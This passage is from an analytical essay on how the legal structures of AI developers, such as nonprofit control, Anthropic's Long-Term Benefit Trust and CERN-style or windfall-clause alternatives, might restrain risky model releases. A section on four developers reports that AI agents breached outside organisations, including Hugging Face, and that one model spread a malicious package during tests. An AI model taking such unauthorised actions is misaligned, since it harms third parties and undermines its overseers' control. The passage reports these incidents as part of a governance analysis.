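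The timing probably explains much of this. Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could refuse to sell unless Google accepted their terms. Afterwards Google owned the laboratory and paid for its work, so the managers had little to offer in exchange for independence except a promise not to leave. Google also had more to lose by granting independence by then, because its chief executive regarded AI as key to the company's future.

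OpenAI's nonprofit established its control over the company in 2019, before Microsoft invested. When OpenAI tried to end that control five years later, the nonprofit held the rights, and two attorneys general could defend them as charitable assets. DeepMind was an ordinary company and had no public official with a duty to take its side. A laboratory that wants nonprofit control therefore needs to secure it before taking investors' money, in a form that someone outside the company can enforce. Even then, early terms may not last, just as OpenAI's profit caps did not last.

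### Working with a smaller budget

A nonprofit may not need OpenAI's budget to do useful work on frontier AI. Much of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, and Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns this from the leader could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost. If exploration takes nine-tenths of the computing, a follower that skipped all of it would need about $490 million instead of nearly $5 billion. That is still more than twice Ai2's yearly income, but a government could pay it from a modest research budget.

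Followers have stayed close to the leaders on some measures. United Nations University reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 25-point gap means people would prefer the higher-ranked model about 54% of the time. But Arena measures which answers people like, so its rankings are weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack or do research without help.

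Other useful work, such as METR's tests and Ai2's specialised models, needs no frontier training run at all, though LawZero's may.

A follower also depends on leaders to reveal what they learn, and leaders have reasons to reveal less as the technology becomes more valuable and more dangerous. Keeping up with them in every area is expensive too. DeepSeek is known for training good models at low cost, but by October 2026 it was close to raising $12 billion, according to Nairametrics. That is 58 times Ai2's income for 2024.

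## Whether a body without owners makes safer decisions

A laboratory without shareholders gives up the easiest way to raise money, so the nonprofit form is worthwhile only if it leads to safer decisions. A developer decides safely, in this sense, when it takes full account of harm outside the organisation, for example by delaying a model that might help criminals even though the delay reduces sales.

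### The argument for having no owners

The argument runs in four steps, which come from different people.

1. No owner gains from haste. Hansmann argued that managers who can't keep the savings from cutting corners have less reason to cut them. OpenAI's founders applied much the same idea to AI in 2015.
2. Directors may lawfully give up income. The blogger jeanne-s (2026), in an explainer on how OpenAI and Anthropic govern themselves, points out that a nonprofit's board can walk away from money because it has no shareholders to answer to.
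3. The public keeps the gains. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring, whom jeanne-s quotes, argue that humanity bears most of the risk of AGI and so deserves most of the benefit.
4. An attorney general can enforce the purpose. In a PBC, by contrast, only shareholders can do so, as jeanne-s notes.

Suppose waiting three months to fix a flaw would cost a developer $300 million in sales. Releasing the model now carries a 5% chance of doing $20 billion of damage to other people, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Waiting is better for society, and directors who count everyone's losses will wait. But if courts would make the developer pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected bill is $100 million, so directors who think only of shareholders will release the model.

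The second step is weaker than it looks because courts also defer to the directors of ordinary companies, who can justify delaying a product by saying that an accident would eventually hurt shareholders. The nonprofit form matters most when the harm would fall on strangers and the developer would never have to pay for it.

### The argument against

A director can want to release a model early even if they earn nothing from it. Hansmann thought that nonprofit managers like to see their organisations grow, and leading in AI also brings fame and influence over how the technology develops. OpenAI still had no investors when it committed to staying at the cutting edge in its 2018 Charter.

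A board that chooses its own successors also answers to few people, so it can make mistakes that nobody corrects. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about what happens when independent "guardians" can overrule a company's investors to protect a mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that appointed its own members and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission.

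In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Seven American states withdrew nearly $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, and the company lost more than $20 billion of market value within months. Some of that fall had other causes, since investors also disliked Unilever's failed bid for a healthcare business in January 2022. Later that year Unilever gave the Israeli firm permanent rights, against the board's wishes, and it has since split off its ice cream business.

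Fried thinks the same thing happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors believed that Altman could not lead a safe OpenAI. He stayed, while most of them left and several safety researchers followed. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved with no nonprofit at all, so Fried can't show that the attempt to remove Altman made it less safe. Fried also leaves out a later benefit. In 2025 two attorneys general could insist on a veto over dangerous releases because there was still a charity for them to protect.

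Staff and lenders can press as hard as shareholders. In the example above, a nonprofit with $200 million in the bank and salaries to pay can't survive a delay that costs $300 million, however much its directors care about the public. Staff pressure can also favour caution. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. But Coxon had to leave to be heard, and one resignation doesn't threaten a company as much as 730 employees threatening to resign did at OpenAI.

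The last objection is that a competitor may be about to release a model with the same flaw, in which case waiting costs $300 million and leaves most of the danger in place. Even a director who counts everyone's losses might then release the model. Amodei similarly argues in his essay that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian governments, though he also calls building it too fast reckless. But a less careful rival nearly always exists, so a laboratory can use this reasoning to justify almost any release. OpenAI tried to address this problem in its Charter by promising to help a careful rival, a promise it has never had to keep.

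### What the record supports

Some nonprofits turn down money to protect their mission. METR refuses fees from the developers it tests, and EleutherAI turned down $100 million to stay a charity. Both are small, and neither had investors or thousands of employees to disappoint. But SRI needed the contracts, so it kept doing military research after it left Stanford. At Los Alamos, staff kept breaking safety procedures after the laboratory returned to nonprofit owners.

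A company can also refuse income. Anthropic kept its limits on military use in 2026 at the risk of losing government business. jeanne-s looked for evidence that Anthropic's independent trust had influenced the decision, found none, and concluded that Amodei seemed to have made it.

Attorneys general have acted at Battelle, the Hershey Trust and OpenAI, each time in a dispute over money or a sale. The 2025 agreement with OpenAI is the best evidence that they can also make decisions safer, because they used their power over a deal to obtain safety rules. California's later suit against OpenAI didn't rely on charity law.

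### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic wanted some of the same protection without a nonprofit parent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five experts with no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of its board over time. The trustees choose their own successors, as the boards of many nonprofits do. Anthropic announced that the trustees' appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

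That majority is less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The founders control the vote for the second three, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast it. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or any removal. Founders will probably control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, will sit on it.

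In a dispute over a risky release, the trust could therefore count on at most three votes from directors it alone had chosen. Someone the founders' side had also accepted would cast the deciding vote.

The trust can't stop a release itself, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can't dismiss the chief executive either. It can only elect and remove directors, who would have to do these things. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release without asking the company's board. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

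#### Who can abolish the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early forum post, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or rewrite the trust. Hwang and Lund made a similar criticism. Fried saw the same power as a strength, because trustees who knew that investors could remove them would not push too far. But a trust that backs down whenever investors object strongly can win only concessions that cost them little, so it could not secure something as expensive as a long delay to a major model.

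NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust now requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. Any one co-founder can therefore block it.

The danger now comes from founders and employees. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that they could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the two groups together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though holdings vary widely. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would reduce the average holding by more than $4 million on paper.

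The founders have more at stake, since each holds shares worth over $20 billion. They have said they will give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, but the commitment is voluntary, and a founder who honoured the pledge would still have at least $4 billion. The company has also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These pledges affect who gets the money but don't give anyone a say over model releases.

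Anthropic's filing warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The warning doesn't oblige anyone to make a cautious choice. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

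Once most of the founders have left, their special voting share will disappear. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. He doubts this will do much for safety, because he sees the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

### Four developers in 2026

The four largest American developers of frontier AI have three kinds of legal structure. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by a nonprofit. Anthropic is a PBC with a trust. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, although their founders hold enough shares with extra votes to outvote other investors.

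OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In the same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

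Both companies then slowed some of their work. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

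| Developer | Agents' unauthorised access to outside systems | Pauses and limits | Commitments weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (PBC under a nonprofit) | Hugging Face | Training pauses in August and September; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Profit caps removed; safeguards may loosen if a rival's do |
| Anthropic (PBC with a trust) | Four disclosed incidents | Riskier training and outside cyber tests paused for several weeks | Pledge to pause without adequate safeguards |
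| Google (ordinary company) | None widely reported | Limited first access to Gemini 4 Argon | Pledge not to build AI for weapons, dropped in 2025 |
| Meta (ordinary company) | None widely reported | A Muse model delayed | Enthusiasm for open release reduced in 2025, arguably a cautious step |

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised its safety policy so that it would not pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI's nonprofit still had full control at the time. A charity and a company with shareholders thus both loosened their promises in response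 to competition.

Critics think Anthropic had changed its position before. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, summarises the claim that its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and then released models that advanced the frontier. This claim is harder to check than one about a published pledge, because it concerns what people understood from conversations.

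Amodei promised on the day of the share sale that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a more limited commitment, under which Anthropic will admit outside evaluators by itself but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei also compared AI development to driving, telling CNBC that AI's help had made it possible to go 200 miles per hour instead of 60 and that Anthropic might choose 90, which would still be 50% faster than before. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

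The companies' lobbying doesn't follow their legal forms closely either. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, the one developer with a controlling nonprofit, opposed it, as did Google and Meta, which are ordinary companies. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. According to jeanne-s, the changes included narrower powers for the attorney general to sue before any harm had occurred.

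#### Why four cases prove little

On this record, the two developers with special safety structures had known breaches and the two ordinary companies did not. Four developers are too few to show that such structures cause breaches. If breaches were unrelated to legal form and happened at two of the four developers at random, they would happen at these two one time in six. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and warns that six cases can suggest patterns but can't establish causes.

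The counts also depend on what developers reveal. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have run more tests of hacking ability, with more capable models, and so had more chances for something to go wrong.

Another problem is that founders choose their company's legal form, which makes the effect of the form hard to isolate. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that gave safety more priority, and they then designed the trust. If Anthropic behaves more cautiously than Meta, the founders' beliefs could explain both the caution and the trust. Comparing OpenAI before and after its October 2025 restructuring avoids some of this problem, but its models became far more capable over the same period.

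A better test would need records of particular decisions, showing what the directors knew, what the developer would have lost by delaying and who argued for a delay. Few developers publish such records.

### Other ways to restrain a developer

The table compares the two existing structures with four alternatives. In the table, "sue" means to sue over neglect of the public purpose. A person injured by a model may have an ordinary claim for damages under any of these structures.

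| Structure | Who can stop a release | Who pays | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC under a nonprofit | Managers, the board, the nonprofit's safety committee | Investors and customers | Attorneys general; shareholders above a threshold |
| PBC with a trust | Managers and the board | Investors and customers | Shareholders above a threshold |
| Government-owned laboratory with a hired manager | The government and the manager | Taxpayers | Mainly the government |
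| Intergovernmental body | Member governments | Member governments | Member governments |
| Company with a windfall clause | Managers and the board | Investors and customers; shareholders fund the pledge | The promised recipients, if the pledge is binding |
| Company open to investors worldwide | Managers, the board and the host government | Investors anywhere, and customers | Shareholders and the host government |

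Anthropic's share sale made it easier for shareholders to use one of these rights, the right to sue over the company's mission. Delaware law lets shareholders of a PBC bring such a suit if together they hold 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so 2% would have been $35 billion. A small group of investors who care about safety could now sue with $2 million in shares. They would probably lose, because directors need only a plausible reason for the balance they struck. jeanne-s cites legal writing that found no reported case of a shareholder winning such a suit.

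A government-owned laboratory does not depend on sales, so it does not need to release a model to pay its bills. The government can stop the work or, as at Los Alamos, replace the manager. But it is also the customer, and a government that wanted an AI system for its armed forces could be impatient for results. Much of the work would be secret, so courts and the public would have little to examine.

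#### An intergovernmental laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an international AI laboratory. Its member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. In an AI laboratory run this way, no country could speed up a release alone, and the members would share the results instead of racing one another.

An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would be hard to fund, since CERN's budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, well under half of what OpenAI spent on computing for research in 2024. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results and forbids military work. An AI laboratory could not safely publish everything, and governments would find it hard to agree on what counted as military. Unless both the United States and China joined, some of the strongest competitors would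 remain outside. CERN's convention lets member states take disputes with one another to the International Court of Justice, but outsiders would have little recourse, since international organisations usually have immunity from national courts.

#### Sharing the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes another approach, in which a developer promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large relative to the world economy. For example, a company might pledge 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output. World output is about $110 trillion, so the threshold would be $1.1 trillion. A company with a yearly profit of $1.5 trillion would owe $80 billion, and one with a profit of $500 billion would owe nothing.

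The clause costs little today, so it is easier to sign. It could also reduce the temptation to rush, since the company that won the race would keep less of the profit, but a company that keeps 80% of its profit above a trillion dollars still has a very strong reason to win. The clause gives nobody a new power to stop a model, and it lasts only as long as the contract behind it. OpenAI's profit caps were a stricter version of the same idea, and OpenAI removed them before they had paid the nonprofit anything.

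In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that companies should develop AGI under safety rules set by their host government, and that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy shares in them. Foreign countries that owned part of the leading developer would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom doesn't claim the model is ideal, but he argues that it is more workable than a secret national project or a CERN for AGI, because company law, stock markets and property rights already exist.

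Shares go to people with savings, so most of the world's poor would own nothing unless someone bought shares for them. Wider ownership also means more people lose money when a developer waits. Anthropic's listing partly tested the idea by letting ordinary investors buy shares in a leading developer, though it gave them almost no say. Under Bostrom's model, the host government would therefore be mainly responsible for stopping a dangerous release.
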